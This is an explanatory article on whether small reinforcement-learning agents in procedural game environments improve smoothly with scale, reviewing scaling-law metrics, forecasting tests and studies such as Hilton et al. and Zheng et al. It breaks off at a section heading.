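# Do simple agents trained in varied environments improve smoothly with scale?

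## What exactly is being asked, and why is the answer not obvious?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a machine-learning system's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the amount of training data, or the compute (the arithmetic operations that training uses). The best-known scaling laws describe language models, whose prediction error falls smoothly as these quantities grow. An agent is a program that observes an environment, picks actions and learns to collect reward. Whether agents improve as regularly as language models do is a separate question. Much of the research on it uses small neural networks, trained from scratch in games and simulated worlds that a program can generate in great variety.

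### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as a jump. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that turns observations into probabilities over the possible actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return:

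R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r_t is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps. Both the environment and the policy usually involve chance, so studies tend to report the mean return over many episodes. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to a high return become more likely.

Each step counts as one environment interaction, and these interactions are the agent's training data. The agent generates this data by acting, whereas a language model learns from existing text that doesn't change in response to what the model does during training. If the agent never happens to reach the reward, it has no example of success to learn from. Whenever its policy changes, the experience it learns from next changes too.

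A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. In a training run, the seed fixes the network's starting parameters and later random events. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different returns. In a procedural environment, where a program generates the levels, a seed also determines the layout of each level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on levels from one set of seeds and test it on levels it has not seen.

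### The test beds

The online bibliography *'RL scaling' directory* lists Procgen as a set of 16 procedurally generated environments that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2019. One of them, CoinRun, is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, past pits, saws and moving enemies. Another, StarPilot, is a side-scrolling shooter in which the player steers a spaceship, dodges fire and shoots down enemy craft. A new seed rearranges the platforms in CoinRun or the waves of enemies in StarPilot, but the aim of the game stays the same.

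Craftax is a longer game on a grid, built from the survival game Crafter with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. The player cuts wood, makes a pickaxe, mines stone and iron, and descends through dungeon floors, while finding food and water and fighting monsters. Early choices still matter much later, since a player without the right tools cannot mine the materials for better ones.

XLand is a three-dimensional simulated environment that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to train agents on a very wide range of games. *Proposal*, a 2021 post by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner on scaling laws for agents, defines its terms. A world is a region of simulated space with its own terrain and objects. A goal is a condition on the state of that world, which the designers write as a logical formula that combines simple statements such as "yellow sphere on green floor". A game gives each player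 one goal, and a task consists of a world, a game and a set of other players whose policies are fixed.

DeepMind did not release XLand, and training in it takes a lot of computing time. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, give the example of Ada, a later DeepMind agent that takes five weeks to train in XLand. Their own library applies the same idea to a grid world, an environment made of cells with simple objects and discrete actions, and runs at millions of steps per second. The agent sees only part of the grid. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick up or put down an object, or toggle something, and it carries one object at a time.

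In one of their sample tasks, the goal is to have a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid has no red circle at the start. The agent has to pick up a blue pyramid and put it down beside a purple square, which turns both objects into a single red circle, and then carry that circle to the green one. If the agent instead puts the purple square beside a yellow circle, it can no longer solve the task in that attempt. In the experiments of Nikulin and colleagues, the agent is not given the rules or the goal. It has to discover them by experiment and remember them across attempts, while the objects start in new positions each time. The designers set the default time limit at three times the number of cells, or 1,875 steps on a 25-by-25 grid, so that an agent without memory could not try everything on every attempt.

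### Levels, tasks and rule sets

"More varied training" can mean a new layout (a level), a new goal under the same rules (a task), or new rules for how the world behaves (a rule set). *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), offers definitions that help distinguish these. It defines an environment as an executable rule set with six parts: the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, the possible observations, the process that produces them, and the signals, such as reward, that the environment sends back. A task consists of a goal, constraints, initial conditions and a test of success, and doesn't change the rules.

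Their taxonomy distinguishes three kinds of scaling. Trajectory scaling collects more or better records of play in the same environment on much the same tasks. Task scaling widens the range of goals, constraints or initial conditions, and environment scaling widens the range of rule sets. The taxonomy has no separate category for levels, but a new CoinRun layout fits best under "initial conditions", which makes it a mild form of task scaling.

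| What changes | Example in XLand-MiniGrid | Place in the taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The pyramid and the square start in other cells | Initial conditions, so task scaling |
| Task | The goal becomes a blue pyramid beside the green circle | Task scaling |
| Rule set | Pyramid and square now turn into some other object | Environment scaling |
| None of these | The agent plays more episodes of the same task | Trajectory scaling |

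Zhang and colleagues add a condition on what counts as a new rule set: the agent must be able to notice the difference. For two environments E and E′ they define a behavioural distance,

d(E, E′) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁…z_H | π, E), P(z₁…z_H | π, E′) )

where Π is a class of policies for probing the environment, z_t is the observation, action and signal at step t, H is the number of steps allowed, P is the probability of a given record of play, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. "Sup" picks out the policy that best exposes a difference. If the distance is zero, the two environments are the same as far as the agent can tell, however much their code differs. A rule about two objects that never appear on the grid would raise a count of rule sets and add nothing to the agent's experience.

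The paper's main argument is that agents will adapt to unfamiliar environments only if training varies the rules themselves. This is not an experimental finding, and the paper's examples come largely from language-model agents that use software tools. The distinction between new rules and new layouts is still useful for small agents, because success on new CoinRun layouts is no evidence that an agent can adapt to new rules.

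Real test beds do not always separate the depths of variety. In XLand-MiniGrid, a "ruleset" fixes both the goal and the rules, so drawing a new one can change both at once. More varied tasks are also often harder. Nikulin and colleagues supply four collections of tasks (trivial, small, medium and high) with a million rulesets each, and the medium and high collections also come in versions with three million. A generator builds each task as a tree, with the goal at the root and the rules that produce the objects it needs below. The trivial tasks have no such chain of rules, while tasks in the more diverse collections have deeper trees and up to eighteen rules, some of them dead ends. If return falls from one collection to the next, the cause could therefore be the wider variety, the longer chains, or both.

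Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, similarly distinguishes solving harder problems that need longer chains of decisions from solving more problems that are no harder than before. He says many earlier scaling studies showed progress on the number of problems. Q-learning methods train an agent to estimate the future return of each action, and Park thinks the current algorithms do not scale to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

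### The curve for language models, and three claims about agents

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In its simplest form the scaling law for this loss is a power law plus a constant:

L(x) = E + A·x^(−α)

L is the loss on text that the model did not train on. The quantity x is whatever researchers increase, whether parameters, data or compute, provided that nothing else limits the model. E is the loss that would remain however large x became, because text is never fully predictable. The positive constant A sets the height of the curve, and the positive exponent α sets how fast it falls. Doubling x multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − E, by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. Halving that part would take 1,024 times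 as much x if α were 0.1, but four times as much if α were 0.5. On a graph with logarithmic axes, L − E against x is a straight line with slope −α.

An agent can be scaled in more ways. Its network can have more parameters, its training can include more interactions, and it can have more memory, so that its policy draws on a longer stretch of past observations. Its training can also cover more environments, at any of the three depths of variety. "More environments" can also mean more copies running in parallel to produce data faster, which has little to do with variety. Nikulin and colleagues report a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as they add parallel copies, up to about 2¹³ on one processor, but they were measuring the simulator's speed, using an agent that acts at random.

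Three claims about agents often travel together under the word "scaling", and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that performance improves with scale. Suppose an agent's mean return is 2.0 after one million interactions, 2.1 after ten million, 7.0 after a hundred million and 7.2 after a billion. The claim holds because the return rose with each increase in interactions.

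A stronger claim is that the improvement follows a simple curve. The invented agent above doesn't meet this standard, since almost all of its gain came in one jump. A good fit is also easy to get with only a handful of points. A power law plus a constant has three adjustable numbers (E, A and α), so it can pass close to those points even if it reflects nothing general about how the agent learns.

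The strongest claim is that the curve predicts larger runs. To test it, researchers must fit the curve to small runs only, state its prediction for a larger one, and then do the larger run. A curve can describe every run so far and still fail this test, for example because the larger agent reaches the highest possible score or because its training becomes unstable.

### The 2021 proposal and its doubts

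The question took a definite form in 2021, after DeepMind reported agents that behaved fairly competently across many XLand games. Some commentators compared the result to the GPT language models. Meulemans and colleagues agreed that XLand was a proof of concept that enough compute could produce fairly general behaviour in agents, but they doubted that anyone could extrapolate from it as from the GPT models. A language model trains on the same language in which people will later use it, whereas XLand is far from any real setting. They asked readers to imagine a GPT-3 that had seen only sentences in the vocabulary of basic English, and how confident anyone would be in projecting its progress onto unrestricted language. They argued that forecasts for agents need an extra dimension for the complexity of the problem.

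A counting argument gives a rough sense of why complexity might matter so much. Take an agent that stores one fixed action for every combination of state and game. With |A| actions, |S| states and |G| games, the number of possible policies is

|A|^(|S|·|G|)

With six actions and 100 states, there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible policies for a single game, a 78-digit number, and 6¹⁰⁰⁰ for ten games, a 779-digit number. The count grows exponentially with states and games but only polynomially with actions. Meulemans and colleagues did not think the amount of training needed would grow like this. A neural network can exploit similarities between states and between games, and early training may rule out most policies quickly. Memory has the opposite effect, because an agent that remembers its past has far more possible policies.

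Their plan was to keep the training algorithm the same and vary the size of the world, the range of goals, the set of actions and the number of other players, along with model size and training. They would then measure how much compute an agent needs to reach a fixed standard, defined as a minimum score on almost all of a large set of test tasks. They preferred a fixed standard to a curve of scores because the scale of a score is somewhat arbitrary and could make a simple relationship look complicated. They did not use an average because excellent results on some tasks can hide complete failure on others. For researchers without DeepMind's resources, they suggested two-dimensional worlds with simple moving bodies, but acknowledged that results there might not carry over to anything larger.

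They also thought it unclear whether clean scaling laws for generalisation in agents exist. Even if such laws exist, each dimension of complexity might need its own, with no simple formula to combine them, and economically valuable tasks might not behave like harder versions of XLand. Reinforcement learning adds complications because an agent must explore to find reward, and many algorithms train on the agent's own estimates of future return, so errors in those estimates can feed back into learning.

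A commenter on the proposal asked for a different law, an "exchange rate" between the diversity of problems and the number of samples. It would tell researchers with a fixed budget of interactions how much extra practice on familiar problems is worth as much as one new problem. The commenter expected diminishing returns from practice on a single problem, but saw no agreed way to measure diversity. XLand has many settings to vary, and some matter far more than others. The commenter therefore suggested setting reinforcement learning aside at first and training sequence predictors on the output of short random programs, because researchers can count exactly how many different programs produced the data.

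Another comment on the post by Meulemans and colleagues discussed episode length. A longer task should be harder to learn, because the agent has to divide credit for a reward among more actions. But extra time also lets a player recover from mistakes, and a chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game that he would win at normal speed. These effects are hard to separate in existing games. Many arcade games amount to a series of short games, and the commenter knew of no environment in which a researcher could lengthen the task without changing anything else.

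## What measurements would count for or against smooth improvement?

Any claim about scaling depends on what researchers plot on the vertical axis. For a language model, they can plot the loss, which is calculated the same way for any text. For an agent, they usually plot mean return, which depends on how many points the game's designers assigned to each event. A jump in the curve can therefore come from a jump in skill or from the way the game awards points.

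### Why mean return can rise unevenly

An agent's mean return can rise slowly and then quickly even if its skill grows steadily. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a game in which the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes only a little more, probably because an agent that survives most of a level will often survive all of it and collect the bonus.

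In an invented task, an agent must carry out ten steps in a row, and one mistake ends the episode. Each tenfold increase in compute halves ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, so ε follows an exact power law in compute. The agent completes the task with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰.

| Compute (relative) | Failure rate per step | Completes all ten steps | Mean number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
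| 1 | 0.2 | 11% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35% | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 60% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 78% | 8.7 |

Completion rises by 24 percentage points, then 25, then 18, although the failure rate per step falls by the same factor each time. An agent with a tenth of the compute in the top row would have a failure rate of 0.4 per step and complete the task only 0.6% of the time. A researcher who saw completion rates of 0.6%, 11% and 35% might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly. If the designers had awarded one point for each completed step, the same three agents would have averaged 1.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points, which would not look like a sudden jump.

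Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same formula to explain apparent jumps in language models, for instance in sums where every digit of the answer has to be right. The formula treats mistakes at different steps as independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. It may be less accurate for a game, since an agent that plays one step badly can start the next from a worse position. They also point out that a small test can fail to detect a weak ability. For example, an agent that completes 0.6% of levels has a 55% chance of failing every level in a sample of 100.

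Averaging scores over a mixture of levels can distort the curve further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, describes cases in which scores on easy examples level off or fall while scores on hard ones improve. These changes can cancel for a while, so the average looks flat and then rises suddenly. Separate curves for easy and hard examples are easier to interpret.

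### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues measure performance in compute instead of points. They use a family of models that differ in size but share a training method. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to the same return, averaged over random seeds. Suppose a return of 10 takes a small network 3 units of compute, a medium one 1 unit and a large one 4 units. Every agent with a return of 10 then has an intrinsic performance of 1, including the large network that used 4.

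The compute-efficient frontier is the best return achieved at each compute budget by a model of any size. On a graph of intrinsic performance against compute, the frontier is the line y = x by definition, so its straightness is no evidence of smooth improvement. For example, the return of the invented agent in the previous section jumped from 2.1 to 7.0 with one tenfold increase in training, after rising only from 2.0 to 2.1 with the one before, and then rose only to 7.2 with the next. The agent would still lie on the line if no other model in its family did better.

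We can still use intrinsic performance to test how model size and data combine. A network falls below the line if it is too small for its compute budget, or so large that the budget runs out before it has seen enough of the game. Hilton and colleagues ask whether one formula in the number of parameters and the number of interactions accounts for all these shortfalls. The data might not have fit such a formula, so a close fit is informative. The researchers use the formula to derive the best model size for each compute budget. They warn that the points on their graph of best size against compute are calculated from the fitted formula, so they lie exactly on that graph's line however well the formula fits the data.

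Intrinsic performance cannot be used to forecast the return from an untried amount of compute. To convert an intrinsic performance of 1,000 units into a return, a researcher must know what return 1,000 units of compute can achieve, and nobody knows that until someone has trained with that much compute. Hilton and colleagues say they cannot extrapolate to unobserved levels of performance without some other metric.

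Estimates of intrinsic performance are also less precise where the frontier is nearly flat. If ten times the compute raises the return only from 7.0 to 7.2, an error of 0.1 in the measured return changes intrinsic performance by a factor of about three. Such noise is one reason Hilton and colleagues smooth their learning curves until they mostly rise. They also leave out the earliest part of training, typically at least the first sixty-fourth. These steps make sense in a study of how size trades off against data, but a smoothed curve cannot show that the original had no setbacks.

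### The fail-to-success ratio

Sometimes an ordinary measure of success turns out to follow a simple curve without anyone having defined it to do so. Hilton and colleagues call this a natural performance metric, and they found one for CoinRun. An episode of CoinRun returns 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. With R as the mean return, the fail-to-success ratio is

F = (10 − R) / R

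The ratio of failures to successes, F, is 1 for an agent that reaches the coin on half of the levels, 0.11 at 90% success, and 0.01 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% adds less than one point to the mean return, R, but divides F by eleven, so progress is still visible in F when R is close to its maximum. In both difficulty modes of CoinRun, F fell roughly as a power law in compute along the frontier. Because R = 10 / (1 + F), a forecast of F also gives a forecast of R.

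However, Hilton and colleagues discarded data from early in training where the ratio was above 0.5, meaning the agent succeeded on fewer than two-thirds of the levels. The simple curve therefore describes only agents that already play CoinRun fairly well, and doesn't show how smoothly they got to that point.

The ratio does not suit every task with two outcomes. In the ten-step example it falls from 8.3 to 1.9, 0.67 and 0.29, or by factors of 4.5, 2.8 and 2.3, so the curve bends on logarithmic axes even though the underlying skill follows an exact power law. The negative logarithm of the completion rate suits that task better, because it roughly halves each time, from 2.23 to 1.05, 0.51 and 0.25. StarPilot has no comparable formula, because its return is a running total of enemies and bonuses.

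### Single-agent Elo

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. On the usual scale, a player who is d points ahead has an expected score of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 80 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2)) = 1/1.631, or about 61%.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) adapt this system to single-player games. Their league consists of the final agent from each training run, plus one agent that acts at random. Every agent plays the same 1,024 levels, which the researchers keep out of training. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level wins that level, and a tie gives each half a win. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo, to find the ratings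 that best reproduce the pairwise win rates. Only differences between ratings have meaning, so they set the random agent's rating to zero by subtracting it from every rating.

The size of a win does not affect the Elo rating, so on a given level, a lead of one enemy counts as much as a lead that includes the ten-point bonus. This may be why Elo can rise evenly where mean return does not. Zheng and colleagues found that Elo extrapolated better than mean return in both StarPilot and Craftax.

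Because the rating ignores margins, it also doesn't show how much better an agent does at the task. Suppose one agent scores 10 on every level, while another scores 9 on 60% of levels and 40 on the rest. The first agent wins 60% of the comparisons, which puts its rating about 70 points ahead, even though the second has a mean return of 21.4 compared with 10. In Craftax, an 80-point gain could come from a few extra items on most levels or from reaching a new dungeon floor on some of them. Zheng and colleagues accept that the rating has no direct meaning in the task and will be less informative where the rewards themselves matter.

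Ratings also depend on the league. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), Elo assumes that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example that breaks this rule, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Given the first two results, the rule predicts that A beats C only 57% of the time. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, and adding near-copies of an agent to the league can greatly increase the prediction error. This matters for scaling studies because they routinely train several near-copies of each agent from different random seeds.

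Agents that never play each other can still beat one another in a cycle when they are compared by their scores on the same levels. For example, A might score 3, 2 and 1 on three levels, while B scores 1, 3 and 2, and C scores 2, 1 and 3. A single rating for each agent cannot represent the result, which is that B beats A on two of the three levels, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two.

Board games offer a firmer reference point when perfect play is known. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and rate every agent relative to it. As compute increases, the best rating at each compute budget stays near random play at first, then rises roughly in a straight line against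 the logarithm of compute, and levels off at zero. A researcher who saw only the rise and extended it would predict agents that are better than perfect. Zheng and colleagues set their ratings relative to random play, so the ratings measure how much an agent has improved but not how much it could still improve.

### Tests that a claim of smoothness should pass

Researchers should choose the metric before they see the results of the large runs. Hilton and colleagues trained agents to play one-against-one matches in Dota 2, a battle game, and measured their skill with TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo. Their power law fitted poorly at the highest ratings. Adding a constant for the best attainable rating might have improved the fit, but they saw at least two ways to add it and were unsure whether so few data at high ratings justified the extra parameter. Researchers who make such a choice after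 seeing the results can nearly always improve the fit. Meulemans and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable measures of performance, because the form of a scaling law can depend heavily on the measure. Researchers can follow both recommendations if they name all the measures beforehand and report the result for each.

The fitted curve should then predict runs with 10 to 100 times the compute of any run used to fit it. Zheng and colleagues do this, fitting their performance law to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and checking it at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. Success over a shorter distance says little, because almost any gentle curve looks straight over a small enough range. Two invented laws for a failure rate show how slowly they can separate:

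| Compute (relative) | Failure rate halves each time | Failure rate falls towards a floor of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

In the first three rows the laws differ by at most 0.004, which is less than the noise in most experiments with agents. At 10,000 units the law with a floor gives over 50% more failures. A study that fits only a power law will miss the alternative, so it should also fit curves that level off, that jump, or that change slope partway. Hilton and colleagues mention the last kind, "broken" power laws, as another way to deal with uneven returns. Since extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve the fit to the small runs, the comparison has to use larger runs that weren't used to fit any of the formulas.

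Poor tuning can look like a limit to scaling. Researchers choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the network's parameters. Hilton and colleagues found that it was by far the most important hyperparameter and that its best value can vary substantially with model size and compute budget. If a study tunes the learning rate for a small network and keeps it for large ones, the large ones may do worse than they could, which would flatten the curve. For Procgen, Hilton and colleagues tuned one model size and then scaled the learning rate in proportion to 1/√width, so a network four times as wide used half the rate.

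Training length needs similar care. Many runs change the learning rate on a schedule set for their planned length, so a snapshot from the middle of a long run may be worse than the end of a shorter run that used the same compute. Separate runs would have taken too much compute for Hilton and colleagues, so they used snapshots and treat their exponents as uncertain as a result. Zheng and colleagues trained separately for each budget. At each of seven small budgets, they searched over seven learning rates, seven batch sizes (the amount of experience in each update) and four model sizes, then extrapolated the best settings. At ten times the fitted compute, they checked the settings, the model size and the performance forecast separately. At a hundred times, they had enough compute for only one configuration, so an error there could come from any of the three.

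Each point on the curve should come from enough seeds, and the graph should show an interval around it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that, on a benchmark of Atari games, the usual practice of reporting a single average often led to substantially different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. It recommends intervals, graphs of how scores vary across runs and tasks, and the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the results. Hilton and colleagues used three seeds for each Procgen setting and one for Dota 2. They also picked CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot partly because learning curves in these games vary less than in the rest of Procgen. This reduces noise, but it also means their results come from games where curves were likely to look regular.

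When runs either succeed or fail outright, the interquartile mean can exaggerate changes in the success rate. If the number of runs scoring 1 falls from eight in ten to two in ten, and the rest score 0, the interquartile mean drops from 1 to 0, while the ordinary mean drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Zheng and colleagues use the interquartile mean over ten seeds for each configuration, so a graph of the individual runs would be useful alongside their curves.

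To test whether agents improve at more than handling new layouts, the test levels must differ from the training levels in more than layout. Meulemans and colleagues suggest withholding certain colours and objects, or whole types of game, until the test. They add that the test set needs enough tasks at the difficulty being studied, even if training includes many easier ones. Otherwise the curve may mostly reflect progress on the easy tasks.

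A study should report the worst results as well as the typical ones. Suppose an agent scores 0.95 on ninety tasks out of a hundred and 0 on the other ten, and a larger agent scores 0.97 on the same ninety and still 0 on the rest. The mean and the median have both improved, but the lowest tenth of scores are still 0. Meulemans and colleagues propose averaging the scores in the lowest percentiles, after rescaling each task's scores to run from that of a random policy to that of the best possible one. Their preferred standard, a minimum score on nearly all tasks, works as a fixed target but can mislead when plotted against scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the chance of exceeding a threshold can change sharply while the underlying score changes gradually.

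### Results that would count against smoothness

Forecasts that are consistently too high or consistently too low suggest that the real curve bends away from the fitted one. If the errors were only noise, large runs would land above the forecast about as often as below it. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the errors in StarPilot and Craftax had opposite signs at ten times the fitted compute, but at a hundred times both forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high. With two environments, chance alone would put both errors on the same side half the time, so this result is a reason for concern but does not yet refute smooth improvement. The same result in six or seven more environments would be hard to explain by chance.

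Learning curves for different model sizes can cross once and still be consistent with a scaling law. A small network can play more of the game with the same compute and often leads at first, and a larger one overtakes it as the budget grows. Repeated crossings are harder to reconcile with a scaling law. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues saw a larger model lead at 10¹⁴ operations, fall behind at 3×10¹⁴ and lead again at 10¹⁵. A rule in which the best model size always grows with compute can't reproduce that reversal, even if it works well across the whole range.

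A plateau followed by a jump is harder to judge, because the scoring system can produce one, as in the ten-step task. Researchers can look for steady improvement beneath it, for example in how often the agent completes each step. If that rate also stays flat and then jumps, the jump is in the learning itself. The timing of the plateau also matters. Hilton and colleagues left out the first 3 million interactions in Procgen and the first 2 billion in Dota 2, because their law did not fit the opening phase. Leaving out a start-up period is reasonable if the claim covers only what comes after it.

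Training runs with different random seeds can also split into a group that has learned a skill and a group that hasn't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, performance could rise almost in a straight line for one seed number and jump for another, with the same data and settings.

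Let q be the share of runs that succeed and m the mean score of those runs. If failed runs score about zero, the overall mean is roughly q × m. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 20%. Across all seeds, they found that q and m both rose mostly gradually with network size, while the most common score jumped. In a counting task, the overall mean even fell over part of the range because q fell, although m kept rising. They also found that successful runs appeared suddenly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer.

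These experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, so they show only what can happen. If agents behave in the same way, a smooth average would be a poor guide to any single run. When half the seeds fail, the mean describes neither the failed runs nor the successful ones, and a laboratory that has the budget for only one large run faces about an even chance of failure. A useful forecast would have to give q and m separately.

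### Can a change of metric make any curve smooth?

With enough freedom to transform the score, a researcher can make any rising curve look smooth, which is an objection to much of the above. If the best return R rises with compute C, each value of R corresponds to one value of C. Replacing each return with that value of compute, as intrinsic performance does, turns the curve into a straight line.

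A transformation that preserves the order of scores cannot turn a fall in mean return into a rise. It also cannot remove a double crossing, where two models' curves cross twice, because whichever model is ahead at each point stays ahead. The same transformation must also apply to every model size, so even if it straightens the frontier, the positions of the other curves can still be tested.

Evidence on whether language models gain abilities suddenly is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues removed apparent jumps by changing the metric, and created new ones in image models the same way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, such as the probability given to the correct answer, and still found sudden improvement. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found also persisted under a continuous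 measure of error.

Finding the right transformation can also require knowledge that nobody has in advance. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Height is the obvious thing to measure there. For many real tasks, especially those that need a chain of reasoning, researchers may not know how to divide the work into predictable parts until some system has solved the task.

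Researchers can settle the matter by choosing the transformation using small runs and then predicting the results of large ones. Suppose a researcher has only the first two results from the ten-step task, completion rates of 11% and 35%, and doesn't know the formula behind them. For each of three metrics, the researcher plots the two results against the logarithm of compute and draws a straight line through them.

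| Quantity extended as a straight line | Forecast at 100 units | Forecast at 1,000 units | Forecast at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 59% | 83% | 107% |
| Logarithm of the fail-to-success ratio | 70% | 91% | 98% |
| Logarithm of the negative log of the completion rate | 61% | 79% | 90% |
| Actual completion rate | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The lines for the raw completion rate, the negative logarithm and the fail-to-success ratio all fit the small runs perfectly. A test at 100 units of compute, ten times the larger of those runs, rules out the fail-to-success line but can't distinguish between the other two. The raw completion line predicts a rate 5 points too high at 1,000 units and an impossible rate at 10,000. The negative logarithm line's predictions stay within 2 points throughout.

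The comparison works because every forecast converts back into a completion rate. Errors in Elo and in mean return have no such common unit, so it is harder to say how much better one metric predicts than the other. A researcher can express both errors in compute by finding, for each metric, the amount of compute at which the fitted law predicts the score the agent actually reached. If the fitted line rises by 240 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the slope that Zheng and colleagues fitted for StarPilot, an agent that falls 80 points short has the score the law predicts for a run with less than half the compute.

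## Do size and training follow a predictable law within one procedural environment?

Researchers knew that larger networks tend to learn procedural games faster before they had a formula for the effect. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained three widths of the same network on the 16 Procgen games, each with about four times as many parameters as the last. Averaged over the games, the wider networks needed fewer interactions to learn and did better on unseen levels, though some games benefited more than others. An older, smaller type of network almost completely failed to learn.

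Three sizes are enough to show that performance improves with scale, but they reveal little about the shape of the curve. In a later study, Hilton and colleagues fitted one formula to many network sizes and training lengths. In another, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted simple laws to small training runs, then ran larger ones to check the forecasts.

### One formula for size and experience

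Procgen was one of three settings that Hilton and colleagues studied. They trained agents there on the easy and hard modes of CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, a game of steering between walls and collecting fruit. Their networks had from about 19,000 to 9.9 million parameters, or 1/64 to 8 times the default number, and each trained for 200 million interactions. They used a variant of PPG, which is closely related to PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

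The one-against-one Dota 2 experiments used PPO and a network with memory, and training ran for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion interactions. The third setting was a toy task based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agent sees a digit and earns a point for naming it correctly. The next digit doesn't depend on the agent's answer, so the agent has nothing to explore or plan.

Across all three settings, the same formula fitted the learning curves closely once the opening phase of training was over:

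I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to reach the same return. N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are positive constants. The left side shrinks as the agent improves. On the right, the first term is the shortfall from a small network and the second is the shortfall from limited experience. With unlimited experience, the second term disappears and only network size limits performance.

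The formula implies that the best network size is a power of the compute budget. Compute is roughly proportional to N × E, because the network has to process every interaction. On a fixed budget, a network that is 1% larger gets about 1% fewer interactions. The size term then falls by about α_N per cent, and the experience term rises by about α_E per cent. At the best size the gain and the loss cancel:

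α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c/E)^(α_E)

The two terms therefore have the same ratio at every budget. Suppose the budget grows by a factor k and the best size grows by k^a, which leaves a factor of k^(1−a) for interactions. The size term shrinks by a factor of k^(a·α_N) and the experience term by k^((1−a)·α_E). These factors are equal only if

a = α_E / (α_N + α_E)

The exponent a doesn't depend on k, so the best network size is proportional to C^a, where C is compute. In the hard mode of StarPilot, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, which makes a about 0.54. With ten times the compute, the best network is then about 3.5 times as large and trains on about 2.9 times as many interactions.

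| Environment | Exponent for best size | Growth in best size for ten times the compute | Network sizes on the fitted frontier (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 19,000 to 311,000 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 2.7 times | 44,000 to 587,000 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 4.5 times | 19,000 to 5 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 3.5 times | 19,000 to 1.2 million |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 2.5 times | 19,000 to 175,000 |
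| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 2.6 times | 44,000 to 587,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | 5.8 times | 512 to 2.1 million |

In the toy digit task the exponent ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

### How firm the exponents are

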